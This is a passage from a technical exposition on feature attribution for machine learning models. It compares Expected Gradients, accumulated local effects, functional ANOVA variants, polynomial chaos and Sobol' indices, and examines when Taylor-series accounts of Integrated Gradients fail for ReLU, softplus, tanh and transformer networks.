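where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance. In the marginal fANOVA of Fumagalli and colleagues, the covariance has a plus sign instead. The signs differ because MacLeod and colleagues centre each main effect so that it averages to zero, whereas Fumagalli and colleagues subtract the average output, which already contains the covariance. With independent features the covariance is zero and the two definitions agree.

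### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients averages the IG scores over baselines $B$ drawn from the data:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_B\left[(x_i - B_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(B + t(x - B)\bigr)\,dt\right].$$

One can draw a baseline and a random point on the line from it to $x$, then average the scaled gradients over many such pairs, instead of computing a full integral for every baseline.

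*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method and tested it on an image classifier, Inception v4. A black pixel can't receive a score with an all-black baseline, but it can with photographs as baselines because it usually differs from them. Discussing Taylor terms, Deng and colleagues similarly note that averaging over baselines prevents the displacement from any single one from dominating the scores.

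The averaged scores add up to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(B)]$. As *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out, they therefore explain the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines. Someone who wants to know why today's forecast differs from yesterday's should use yesterday's input as the only baseline, which reduces the method to IG.

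To see what the method divides, fix one baseline $B$. IG then splits each synergy completely among the features in its set. The synergy is an alternating sum of the outputs $F(x_T, B_{-T})$. Averaging over $B$ turns each of these outputs into the marginal average for $T$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_B\bigl[f_S^{(B)}(x)\bigr] = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_T, X_{-T})\bigr] = f_S^{\text{marginal}}(x).$$

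Fumagalli and colleagues use this identity to classify Expected Gradients as a partial effect of marginal fANOVA. Each feature's attribution includes its whole marginal main effect and some part of every interaction effect it belongs to. The argument also applies to correlated features if we draw complete baselines rather than sampling each feature separately.

In the running example with standard normal features, the integrals give $\tfrac{25}{6}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{11}{6}$ for $x_2$. These scores sum to 6, the output minus its average of 0. The equal split of the interaction, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley, gives $3 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac72$ for $x_1$ and $2 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac52$ for $x_2$.

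| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, $b = (0,0)$ | 29/6 | 7/6 | 6 |
| Expected Gradients | 25/6 | 11/6 | 6 |
| Random Baseline Shapley | 7/2 | 5/2 | 6 |

The Expected Gradients score of $x_2$ is lower than its main effect of 2, so its part of the interaction is negative. The interaction effect of 1 splits into $\tfrac76$ for $x_1$ and $-\tfrac16$ for $x_2$. The negative part comes from the piece $2(x_1^2 - 1)x_2$, which is zero at $(1,1)$ but not between the baselines and the input. Expected Gradients gives $\tfrac23$ of this piece to $x_1$ and $-\tfrac23$ to $x_2$, much as IG gave opposite scores to two features whose synergy was zero. "Partial effect" therefore means only that the parts add up to the interaction, and a part may lie outside the range from zero to the whole.

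Expected Gradients gives all baselines equal weight. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that this makes the attributions suboptimal and unstable, because some baselines are more relevant to a given input than others, and proposes weights that depend on the input. This may give better attribution maps, but the identity above is no longer guaranteed, since the average of $F(x_T, B_{-T})$ is the marginal average only if $B$ follows the data distribution.

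Researchers can also choose a narrower distribution deliberately. *FRInGe* (2026) cites particle physics work that drew baselines only from background events and found the attributions more meaningful than those from a zero baseline. The scores then show how an event differs from background, which is usually what a physicist wants to know.

### Why accumulated local effects fit only loosely

Expected Gradients draws its baselines without regard to the input. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed, combine gradients with conditional averaging. The main effect of feature $i$ is

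$$\int_{z_0}^{x_i} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(X) \,\Big|\, X_i = z\right] dz \;-\; \text{constant},$$

where $z_0$ is near the smallest value in the data and the constant makes the effect average to zero. At each value $z$ one averages the slope over the cases that have about this value, then adds up the average slopes from $z_0$ to $x_i$. In practice one divides the feature's range into intervals and uses differences in output across each interval, so the method also works for decision trees.

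ALE averages only over plausible inputs, as conditional fANOVA does, but its effects differ from the conditional ones. For two features, the slope of the conditional average is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X) \mid X_1 = z\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}(X) \,\Big|\, X_1 = z\right] + \int F(z, x_2)\,\frac{\partial p(x_2 \mid z)}{\partial z}\,dx_2,$$

where $p(x_2 \mid z)$ is the density of $x_2$ given $x_1 = z$. The first part comes from the model's response to $x_1$. The second arises because the typical values of $x_2$ shift as $x_1$ changes. ALE keeps the first part and drops the second.

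Apley drops the second part on purpose. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, the conditional average mixes their effects, as does a regression that omits a relevant variable. For the linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, the conditional main effect of $x_1$ is $(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)x_1$, while ALE gives $\beta_1x_1$, the same as marginal fANOVA. With independent features, the second part vanishes and ALE's main effects equal those of both marginal and conditional fANOVA.

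The definitions all give different decompositions of the model $x_1x_2$. The table below shows how each one decomposes the model's output of 2 at the input $(2,1)$ when the features are standard normal with correlation $\tfrac12$.

| Decomposition | Constant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline fANOVA, $b = (0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal fANOVA | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
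| MacLeod and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Conditional fANOVA | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Each row sums to 2, but the interaction ranges from 0 to 2.5. ALE's main effects are half the conditional ones here because the two parts of the slope happen to be equal for a product.

Fumagalli and colleagues classify ALE under conditional fANOVA. They add that it measures the conditional effect of the derivative, and that its relation to the effects of $F$ itself is hard to state precisely. Apley calls ALE a "fundamentally different decomposition" from functional ANOVA. ALE has its own consistency property, in that applying it to one of its effects returns that effect for the same set of features and zero for every other set.

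### Hermite polynomials in place of Taylor terms

The baseline effects consist of Taylor terms. Marginal effects of independent features also have finer components, but these are orthogonal polynomials. Two functions are orthogonal if the average of their product over the data distribution is zero. For a standard normal feature, the right polynomials are the Hermite polynomials:

$$H_0 = 1, \qquad H_1 = x, \qquad H_2 = x^2 - 1, \qquad H_3 = x^3 - 3x, \qquad \dots$$

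With several features, a degree vector $\kappa$ defines the product $H_\kappa(x) = H_{\kappa_1}(x_1)\cdots H_{\kappa_n}(x_n)$. If the output has finite variance, $F$ is a sum of these products with coefficients $c_\kappa$. Engineers call this sum a polynomial chaos expansion.

The marginal effect of $S$ is the sum of the components whose degree is positive for every feature in $S$ and zero for all others:

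$$f_S(x) = \sum_{\kappa \in \Omega_S} c_\kappa H_\kappa(x).$$

The proof is the same as for Taylor terms, except that we average over a feature instead of setting it to its baseline value. It works because every Hermite polynomial except $H_0$ averages to zero. Sudret and Mai (2014), in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions*, sort the components by the same rule.

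The coefficients correspond as well. For a smooth enough model, integration by parts gives

$$c_\kappa = \frac{1}{\kappa_1!\cdots\kappa_n!}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^{\kappa_1 + \cdots + \kappa_n}F}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}(X)\right].$$

This is the Taylor coefficient with the derivative at the baseline replaced by the average derivative over the data. In the running example, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 + 2x_1^2$. It is 0 at the baseline but averages 2 over the data, so $x_2$ has a main effect only in the marginal version.

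| $\kappa$ | Component | Value at $(1,1)$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $3x_1$ | 3 | 9 |
| $(0,1)$ | $2x_2$ | 2 | 4 |
| $(1,1)$ | $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,1)$ | $2(x_1^2 - 1)x_2$ | 0 | 8 |

The last component is zero at $(1,1)$ but has almost as much variance as $3x_1$, so an interaction that matters for most of the data can be missing from the effects at one input. The components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the model's variance. The main effects have variances 9 and 4, and the pair has $1 + 8 = 9$, for a total of 22.

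One can also build the required structure into a model from the start. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic models that output a distribution instead of a single number. In these models, every effect averages to zero and different effects are uncorrelated by construction. For $n$ features, the model provides all $2^n$ effects in a compact form, and the time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows with $n^2$ instead of exponentially. This shortcut doesn't carry over to a trained neural network, which lacks the built-in structure.

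### Variances and squared derivatives

Sensitivity analysis uses these variances to study which inputs make a model's output vary. The Sobol' index of a set is the variance of its effect divided by the variance of the model. In the running example, the indices are $\tfrac{9}{22}$ for $x_1$, $\tfrac{4}{22}$ for $x_2$ and $\tfrac{9}{22}$ for the pair. The total Sobol' index of a feature is the sum of the indices of all sets that contain it, which gives $\tfrac{18}{22}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{13}{22}$ for $x_2$. The total index is the counterpart of a full effect, but it uses variances instead of values at one input.

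Estimating total indices by random sampling is expensive. Sudret and Mai put the number of model runs at $(n+2)N$ for $n$ features, with $N$ typically between 1,000 and 10,000. When gradients are available, the mean squared derivative is a cheaper measure:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(X)\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$. Its three terms are uncorrelated, so $\nu_1 = 9 + 1 + 16 = 26$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 + 2x_1^2$, and since $\mathbb{E}[X_1^4] = 3$, $\nu_2 = 1 + 12 = 13$.

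These numbers are also weighted sums of the component variances. The derivative of $H_k$ is $kH_{k-1}$, and the average square of $H_k$ is $k!$. So the derivative has an average square of $k^2(k-1)! = k\cdot k!$, which is $k$ times that of $H_k$. If $V_\kappa$ is the variance of a component,

$$\nu_i = \sum_\kappa \kappa_i V_\kappa.$$

For $x_1$ this is $1\cdot 9 + 0\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 8 = 26$, and for $x_2$ it is $4 + 1 + 8 = 13$. The mean squared derivative thus weights each component's variance by its degree in the variable, just as Gradient×Input weights each Taylor term.

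The other weights also have counterparts. IG's weights $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ come from averaging the product of the derivatives at two random inputs whose corresponding features have correlation $r$, then integrating over $r$ from 0 to 1. The average product for a component contains the factor $r^{|\kappa|-1}$, which has the same role as $t^{|\kappa|-1}$ on the straight line.

| Weight on each component's variance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
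|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_i$ (mean squared derivative) | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| $\kappa_i/\lvert\kappa\rvert$ | 89/6 | 43/6 | 22 |
| $1/\lvert S\rvert$ (Shapley value) | 27/2 | 17/2 | 22 |
| 1 (total Sobol' index times 22) | 18 | 13 | 31 |

This correspondence holds for variances but not for the scores at one input. Multiplying the derivative of $x_1^2 - 1$ by $x_1$ gives $2x_1^2$, not $2(x_1^2 - 1)$. Expected Gradients also gave $x_1$ a score of $\tfrac23$ from a component whose value was zero, although any fixed weight times zero is zero.

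Variances also behave better in one respect. A Gradient×Input score can be smaller than the full effect, because Taylor terms of opposite sign cancel. Variances are never negative, and $\kappa_i$ is at least 1 whenever a component contains feature $i$. So the mean squared derivative can never be smaller than the variance of all effects containing the feature. If $D$ is the variance of the model and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of a normal feature, then

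$$\text{total Sobol' index of } i \;\le\; \sigma_i^2\,\frac{\nu_i}{D}.$$

This is a form of the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by the average square of its slope. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes its use for screening features with little computation. If the bound is close to zero, the feature has little effect, alone or in interactions, and one can fix it at a constant value without estimating its Sobol' index.

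A large bound is much less informative. In the running example, the bound for $x_2$ equals its total index, $\tfrac{13}{22}$, because $x_2$ has degree 1 in every component. The bound for $x_1$ is $\tfrac{26}{22}$, which is useless because an index cannot exceed 1.

The weights $\kappa_i$ rely on the features being normally distributed. For a feature distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the derivatives of the usual orthogonal polynomials are not orthogonal to one another. The functions $\cos(k\pi x)$ do have orthogonal derivatives, with weights $k^2\pi^2$ instead of $k$, so the bound becomes $\nu_i/(\pi^2D)$. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) constructs bases of this kind for general distributions and uses a model's gradients to improve estimates of its Sobol' indices.

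All of this assumes independent features. If the features are dependent, the effects can be correlated, and their variances no longer add up to the model's variance.

### Experiments with correlated data

Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly correlation changes the effects. They used only model outputs, not gradients, so their experiments examine the effects themselves, not how IG or Expected Gradients divides them.

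The first test used four standard normal features with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The target was

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so $x_4$ had no influence. They drew 10,000 samples for each of the correlations 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and fitted a regression model with the correct terms, which explained more than 99% of the variance on new data. They then explained the input $(1,1,1,1)$.

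The effects with a baseline at the mean did not depend on the correlation. The marginal effects changed only for $x_3$, in its pure and partial versions. When we know only $x_3$, the product $x_1x_2$ has an average of $\rho$, which adds to the slope of $x_3$. The conditional effects changed far more. The values below follow from the formula for the target, which the fitted models reproduce closely:

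| Effect at $(1,1,1,1)$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, pure, $x_3$ | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Conditional, pure, each of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Conditional, pure, $x_4$ | 0 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Conditional, full, $x_1$ | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature $x_4$ has nearly the same pure effect as the others, because any one feature almost determines the rest. The full effect of $x_1$ nearly disappears for the same reason, since learning $x_1$ adds little once we know the other three features. The conditional pure effects alone would therefore suggest that the model uses $x_4$, and the full effects alone would suggest that it hardly uses $x_1$. The test favours the conditional version in one way, because the researchers used the true conditional distributions rather than estimates.

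The second test used real data from the California housing dataset. Boosted decision trees predicted house prices from features such as location and median income, and the test measured global importance by the variance of the marginal averages $F_S(X)$. Latitude and longitude each had a strong pure effect, and their pairwise interaction was negative. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

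If the features were independent, the pure interaction in this measure would be the variance of the pair's effect, which cannot be negative. Dependence between features adds covariances between effects, which can make the total negative. The negative value for latitude and longitude therefore reflects their dependence in the data as well as anything the model does with them. Fumagalli and colleagues interpret it as redundancy between the two features.

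For a neural network trained on the same data, they measured how much each feature improved the predictions. Latitude and longitude both had negative pure importances, meaning that the network predicted worse when given only one coordinate than when given neither, but the pair had a strong positive interaction. Marginal averaging combines a given latitude with longitudes from across the state, and many of these combinations lie in the Pacific or in Nevada, where the training data contain no houses.

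## Does the Taylor account hold for real neural networks?

The weights $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ divide up the terms of a Taylor series, so they explain an IG score only if the series adds up to $F$ at the input. Every polynomial passes this test, including the running example, but many neural networks do not. A single ReLU unit is enough to show the problem:

$$F = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad x = (1,1), \qquad b = (0,0).$$

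The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the main effects are zero and the pair's synergy is 1. IG moves both features from 0 to 1 together. The slope in each feature is 0 on the first half of this path and 1 on the second, so IG gives each feature $\tfrac12$.

The Taylor terms instead give 0 for both scores, however we weight the terms. $F$ is zero everywhere near the baseline, so all its derivatives there are zero, and so is every Taylor term.

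### A series that stops at the first kink

A network of linear layers and ReLU units is linear between its kinks. More generally, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a network combining ReLUs with any analytic layers is analytic outside a set of measure zero. A randomly chosen baseline therefore almost always has a Taylor series, but the series describes only the region around the baseline. If the non-ReLU layers are linear, the series has only a constant and first-order terms, so it contains no interactions, however strongly the features interact further away.

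Sometimes even the first-order Taylor terms don't exist. In a network without biases, a zero input puts every ReLU at its kink, so the function generally has no derivative at the usual zero baseline. IG still works there because it needs the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, but not at the baseline itself.

### Paths that run along a kink

In the opening example, the line crosses the kink at a single point, which does not affect the average gradient. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, however, the whole line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies on the kink $x_1 = x_2$. The partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on this line, so IG is undefined, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out. The Shapley value does not use derivatives and gives each feature $\tfrac12$.

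Software still returns a number, because common libraries set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. The whole output of 1 goes to $x_2$ if a network computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, but to $x_1$ if it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. These are the same function, so implementation invariance fails in practice. Such ties are plausible, since two equally bright pixels that feed the same maximum stay tied along the whole path from a black baseline.

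Just off the diagonal IG is defined, but it jumps. At $(1.01, 1)$ it gives everything to $x_1$, and at $(1, 1.01)$ everything to $x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in networks with ReLU or max, meaning that no constant limits how much the scores change per unit of change in the input. They also give a condition that prevents this. If the gradient itself is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and the slope in feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, the score of feature $i$ is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

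$$M + \tfrac12\,L \times (\text{width of feature } i\text{'s range}).$$

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Deng and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Taylor expansion does not apply to ReLU networks. They propose to study networks with softplus instead, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same suggestion. Softplus with sharpness $\beta$ is

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\,\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

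It has derivatives of every order and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, so the outputs of the two networks can be as close as one likes. But a function can be perfectly smooth and still have a Taylor series that fails a short distance away. A power series converges only as far as the nearest point where the function breaks down, and complex numbers count as well as real ones. Softplus breaks down where $1 + e^{\beta z} = 0$, and the nearest such points are $\pm i\pi/\beta$. Around a real number $z_0$, the series therefore converges only within a distance of

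$$R = \sqrt{z_0^2 + \frac{\pi^2}{\beta^2}}.$$

In the opening example, $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ goes from $-1$ to $1$, a distance of 2. *Explaining Explanations* illustrates the replacement with a sharpness of $\beta = 10$, which makes $R$ about 1.05 here. The kink was at the middle of the line, and the series diverges shortly after that point. At the input, the degree-20 terms alone add up to about −4,000, although the output rises by only 1.

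A sharper softplus makes this worse, because $R$ shrinks towards 1, the distance to the kink. A smoother one helps only if $\beta$ is below $\pi/\sqrt3 \approx 1.81$, where softplus approximates ReLU poorly. At $\beta = 1.8$, the pair's synergy is 0.40, compared with 1 for the ReLU unit. The rest of the output comes from two main effects of 0.30 each, which the ReLU unit does not have.

The condition is stricter for units with multiple inputs, because we can sort the terms into synergies only if the series converges absolutely. If each input contributes $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ to $z$, the absolute values of these contributions must add up to less than $R$. For example, contributions of +3 and −3 leave $z$ unchanged but violate this condition when $R$ is 1.05.

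Softplus is still a sound way to approximate the IG scores of a ReLU network, even though it does not supply a Taylor series for them. In the opening example, IG gives each feature $\tfrac12$ for every $\beta$, because the features play the same role and $s_\beta(1) - s_\beta(-1)$ is always 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. As $\beta$ grows, the gradients of the softened network converge to those of the original at almost every input. The IG scores also converge, provided that almost every point of the line is one of those inputs.

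The proviso rules out $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the diagonal. If we replace the ReLU in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ with the softplus $s_\beta(z)$, IG gives $\tfrac12$ to each feature at every sharpness $\beta$. If we instead use $s_\beta(z - 1/\beta)$, which also converges to ReLU, IG gives about 0.27 to $x_1$ and 0.73 to $x_2$. The scores therefore depend on which smoothing we choose.

### Smooth networks can fail too

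Lundstrom and Razaviyayn claim that analytic functions equal their Taylor series across the whole box. This is false for $1/(1+x^2)$, and also for ordinary activation functions. For example, $\tanh z$ has poles at $\pm i\pi/2$, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for $|z| < \pi/2 \approx 1.57$.

Take $F = \tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, where the sum is 2. IG gives each feature half of $\tanh 2$, or about 0.48. The scores that IG gives to the Taylor polynomials of $F$ move away from this value:

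| Degree of the Taylor polynomial | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG score of each feature | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.80 | −1.65 | 3.94 |

Networks made only of linear layers and GELU activations in their exact form avoid this problem, because they equal their Taylor series everywhere. But transformers, the usual architecture for language models, also contain softmax and layer normalisation, which both divide by quantities that become zero for certain complex inputs. Layer normalisation divides by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance of a layer's activations. Suppose the activations grow from zero in proportion to $t$ and reach a variance of 1 at the input. The divisor is then $\sqrt{t^2 + \epsilon}$, which is zero at $t = \pm i\sqrt\epsilon$. With the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the series around the baseline converges for only the first 0.3% of the line from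 the baseline to the input.

### Polynomials without a Taylor series

The theorem that a method's scores for monomials determine all its other scores does not have to rely on Taylor polynomials. Other polynomials approximate a function across a whole box. Bernstein polynomials, for example, use the values of $F$ on a grid instead of its derivatives at one point. On the unit square they are

$$B_nF(x_1,x_2) = \sum_{j=0}^n\sum_{k=0}^n F\!\left(\tfrac jn,\tfrac kn\right)\binom nj x_1^j(1-x_1)^{n-j}\binom nk x_2^k(1-x_2)^{n-k}.$$

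If $F$ has continuous first derivatives, then $B_nF$ converges uniformly to $F$, and its first derivatives converge uniformly to those of $F$. Polynomials are therefore dense among such functions.

Now suppose a linear method's scores change only slightly whenever $F$ and its first derivatives change only slightly across the box. IG has this property because, for any polynomial $P$,

$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(F) - \mathrm{IG}_i(P)| \;\le\; |x_i - b_i|\;\max\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

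The score of $F$ is then the limit of the scores of its approximating polynomials. We can write each polynomial in powers of the distances from the baseline, so its score is a finite weighted sum of monomial scores. The monomial scores therefore determine the method's scores for every $F$ with continuous first derivatives, including tanh and softplus networks. Gradient×Input and the Shapley value satisfy the same continuity condition.

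The condition has to involve derivatives, because IG can stay the same while a function's outputs shrink to zero. The functions $\sin\bigl(n(x_1 - x_2)\bigr)/n$ converge uniformly to zero as $n$ grows, but at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$ for every $n$. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* requires continuity in the outputs alone, and builds attributions from functions that are 1 inside a small box and 0 outside it. Every linear method that is continuous in this sense is an integral of $F$ against a fixed measure for each feature and input. The sine example shows that IG is not such a method. The approach suits networks with kinks, and the paper uses it to derive closed formulas for deep ReLU networks.

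What we lose by giving up the Taylor series is a fixed list of terms. The first two Bernstein polynomials of $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ are

$$B_1F = x_1x_2, \qquad B_2F = x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_2^2 - x_1^2x_2^2.$$

Both polynomials equal 1 at $(1,1)$, and the weights $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ give $x_1$ the correct score of $\tfrac12$ each time. For $B_2F$, the score is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. But the term $x_1x_2$ no longer appears in $B_2F$. In general, the weighted sum is correct for every $n$, even though $B_nF$ has no terms of degree $n$ or lower.

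The density argument does not strictly apply to this function, because the function's slope jumps at the kink and continuous slopes cannot converge uniformly to a discontinuous one. The example still works because the polynomials' slopes stay between 0 and 1 and converge everywhere except at the kink, which the line crosses only once.

### A published proof that avoids the series

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a similar approximation to prove that IG is the only method satisfying linearity, completeness, the null-feature axiom and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope of $F$ in feature $i$ never exceeds the slope of $G$ in feature $j$, then $i$'s score for $F$ must not exceed $j$'s score for $G$, where both scores are measured per unit of distance from the baseline, so equal slopes must give equal scores per unit.

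This is enough to derive IG's weights. The slope of $x_1x_2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2$, and so is the slope of $\tfrac12x_2^2$ in $x_2$. With a zero baseline, $x_2$ gets all of $\tfrac12x_2^2$ because it is the only feature in that function, which comes to $\tfrac12x_2$ per unit of $x_2$. So $x_1$ must also get $\tfrac12x_2$ per unit from the product, or $\tfrac12x_1x_2$ in total. Repeating the argument gives the weight $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ for every monomial.

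For other analytic functions, the proof approximates the slope $\partial F/\partial x_i$ by a polynomial and integrates the result. Adding and subtracting a small multiple of $x_i$ gives one polynomial whose slope is always above that of $F$ and one whose slope is always below it. By symmetric monotonicity, the score of $F$ then lies between two values that both converge to the IG score. The proof uses no Taylor series, so it holds for tanh. The paper's separate theorem about monomials relies on convergent Taylor polynomials and has the gap described above.

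Sundararajan and colleagues' earlier uniqueness claim for IG also rested on a theorem that does not apply to all networks. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem came from cost-sharing theory, where costs never fall as demand rises. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, and the claim is false for such functions. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input.

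### How IG adds up terms without listing them

A backward pass at a point on the line returns the derivative of the whole function. If $F$ has a convergent series, this derivative is the sum of the derivatives of all the Taylor terms, and averaging along the line gives every term its weight $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ at once. With $m$ points on the line, IG therefore takes $m$ gradient evaluations, regardless of how many terms the series has or whether there is a series at all.

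Using finitely many points introduces an error that depends on the degree. With ten equally spaced points ending at the input, the average of $t^2$ is 0.385 instead of $\tfrac13$. In the running example this raises the score of $x_1$ from 4.83 to 5.09 and the total from 6 to 6.41. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard bound on the error in the total for this rule:

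$$\frac{L\,\|x-b\|^2}{2m},$$

where $L$ is again the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. A ReLU network has no such constant once its gradient jumps. Jumps of limited size still produce an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so the method works, but the bound cannot say how many points are enough. One can also space the points unevenly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound that depends on how fast the slope changes at each point, and chooses the points to make this bound small.

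Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses $m$ specially placed and weighted points and integrates polynomials up to degree $2m-1$ exactly. Two points are enough for the running example, whose derivatives along the line have degree 2. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) designs a network around this fact. The network processes graphs, such as molecules, and replaces ReLU with the activation $z + \theta z^2$ and normalisation with a learned scaling. Each block at most doubles the degree, so a network with $L$ blocks is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$, and $2^{L-1}$ points give the exact IG scores.

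For this network the Taylor account holds unconditionally, because the series is finite. But the number of points needed rises from 4 with three blocks to 512 with ten, and repeated squaring can make the activations very large. The guarantee covers only the raw score before softmax, not the final probability.

ReLU networks allow a different exact calculation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds the points where the line passes from one linear region to the next. The gradient is constant between these points, so the integral is the sum of each piece's gradient times its length. The opening example used the same calculation, with two pieces.

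Measured errors can be small even with the simple rule. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) integrates gradients to score 16,384 paths through a network. With 8 steps, the fewest tested, the scores already summed to within 1% of the output difference.

However, the scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. For $x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$. Approximating the integral with only the points $t = \tfrac12$ and $t = 1$ gives 0.625 and −0.625, which are almost twice the correct values but still add up to the correct total of zero. The same study also checked individual contributions by comparing each path's contribution with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the differences were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

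### Interactions are much more expensive

IG takes little compute because it returns only one number per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features and therefore about 11.3 billion pairs. Storing a four-byte score for each pair would take about 45 gigabytes per image. The Taylor series has about 570 trillion possible terms of degree three, and the number of synergies, $2^{150{,}528}$, has more than 45,000 digits.

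Methods for images therefore have to search selectively. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pixel with a high IG score and computes its mixed derivatives with all other pixels. It keeps the pixels whose derivative exceeds a threshold, prefers those in the same segment of the image, and repeats the step from the strongest candidate until the set is large enough. By default, it reports five sets per image. It does not use higher-order derivatives because the computation grows exponentially with set size. The threshold, as defined, applies only to positive values, so the search misses pixels that weaken each other's effect.

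Second derivatives aren't useful in ReLU networks without smoothing. If we apply the Integrated Hessians formulas directly to $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the pair gets 0 and each feature gets about 0.15. The total is 0.31 instead of 1 because the formulas omit the kink's contribution. Replacing ReLU with softplus corrects the total, and the pair's score approaches 0.35 as the softplus gets sharper.

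A sharper softplus approximates the original network more closely but makes the integral harder to compute. For a network with one layer, *Explaining Explanations* proves an upper bound on the number of integration points needed, which grows with the square of the sharpness $\beta$. Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy interactions and chose a different smooth approximation.

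*SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the whole network instead of each unit, by averaging its output over Gaussian noise $\delta$ added to the input. Averaging the second derivatives at the noisy inputs would give zero, since each of them is zero. Stein's lemma gets around this by using first derivatives. If the noise is independent across features with variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x+\delta)\bigr] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(x+\delta)\right].$$

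A ReLU network smoothed in this way also has a Taylor series that converges everywhere, which softplus does not give it. But the individual terms can be useless. In the opening example, if the noise gives $x_1 + x_2$ a standard deviation of 0.1, some terms have more than 60 digits and cancel almost completely to leave an output of about 1.

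## Is an attribution better for using the finer detail?

IG can divide an interaction unequally because it uses the function's behaviour between baseline and input, which the Shapley value does not use. Whether this makes IG's scores better depends on what justifies an unequal split.

### Counting factors

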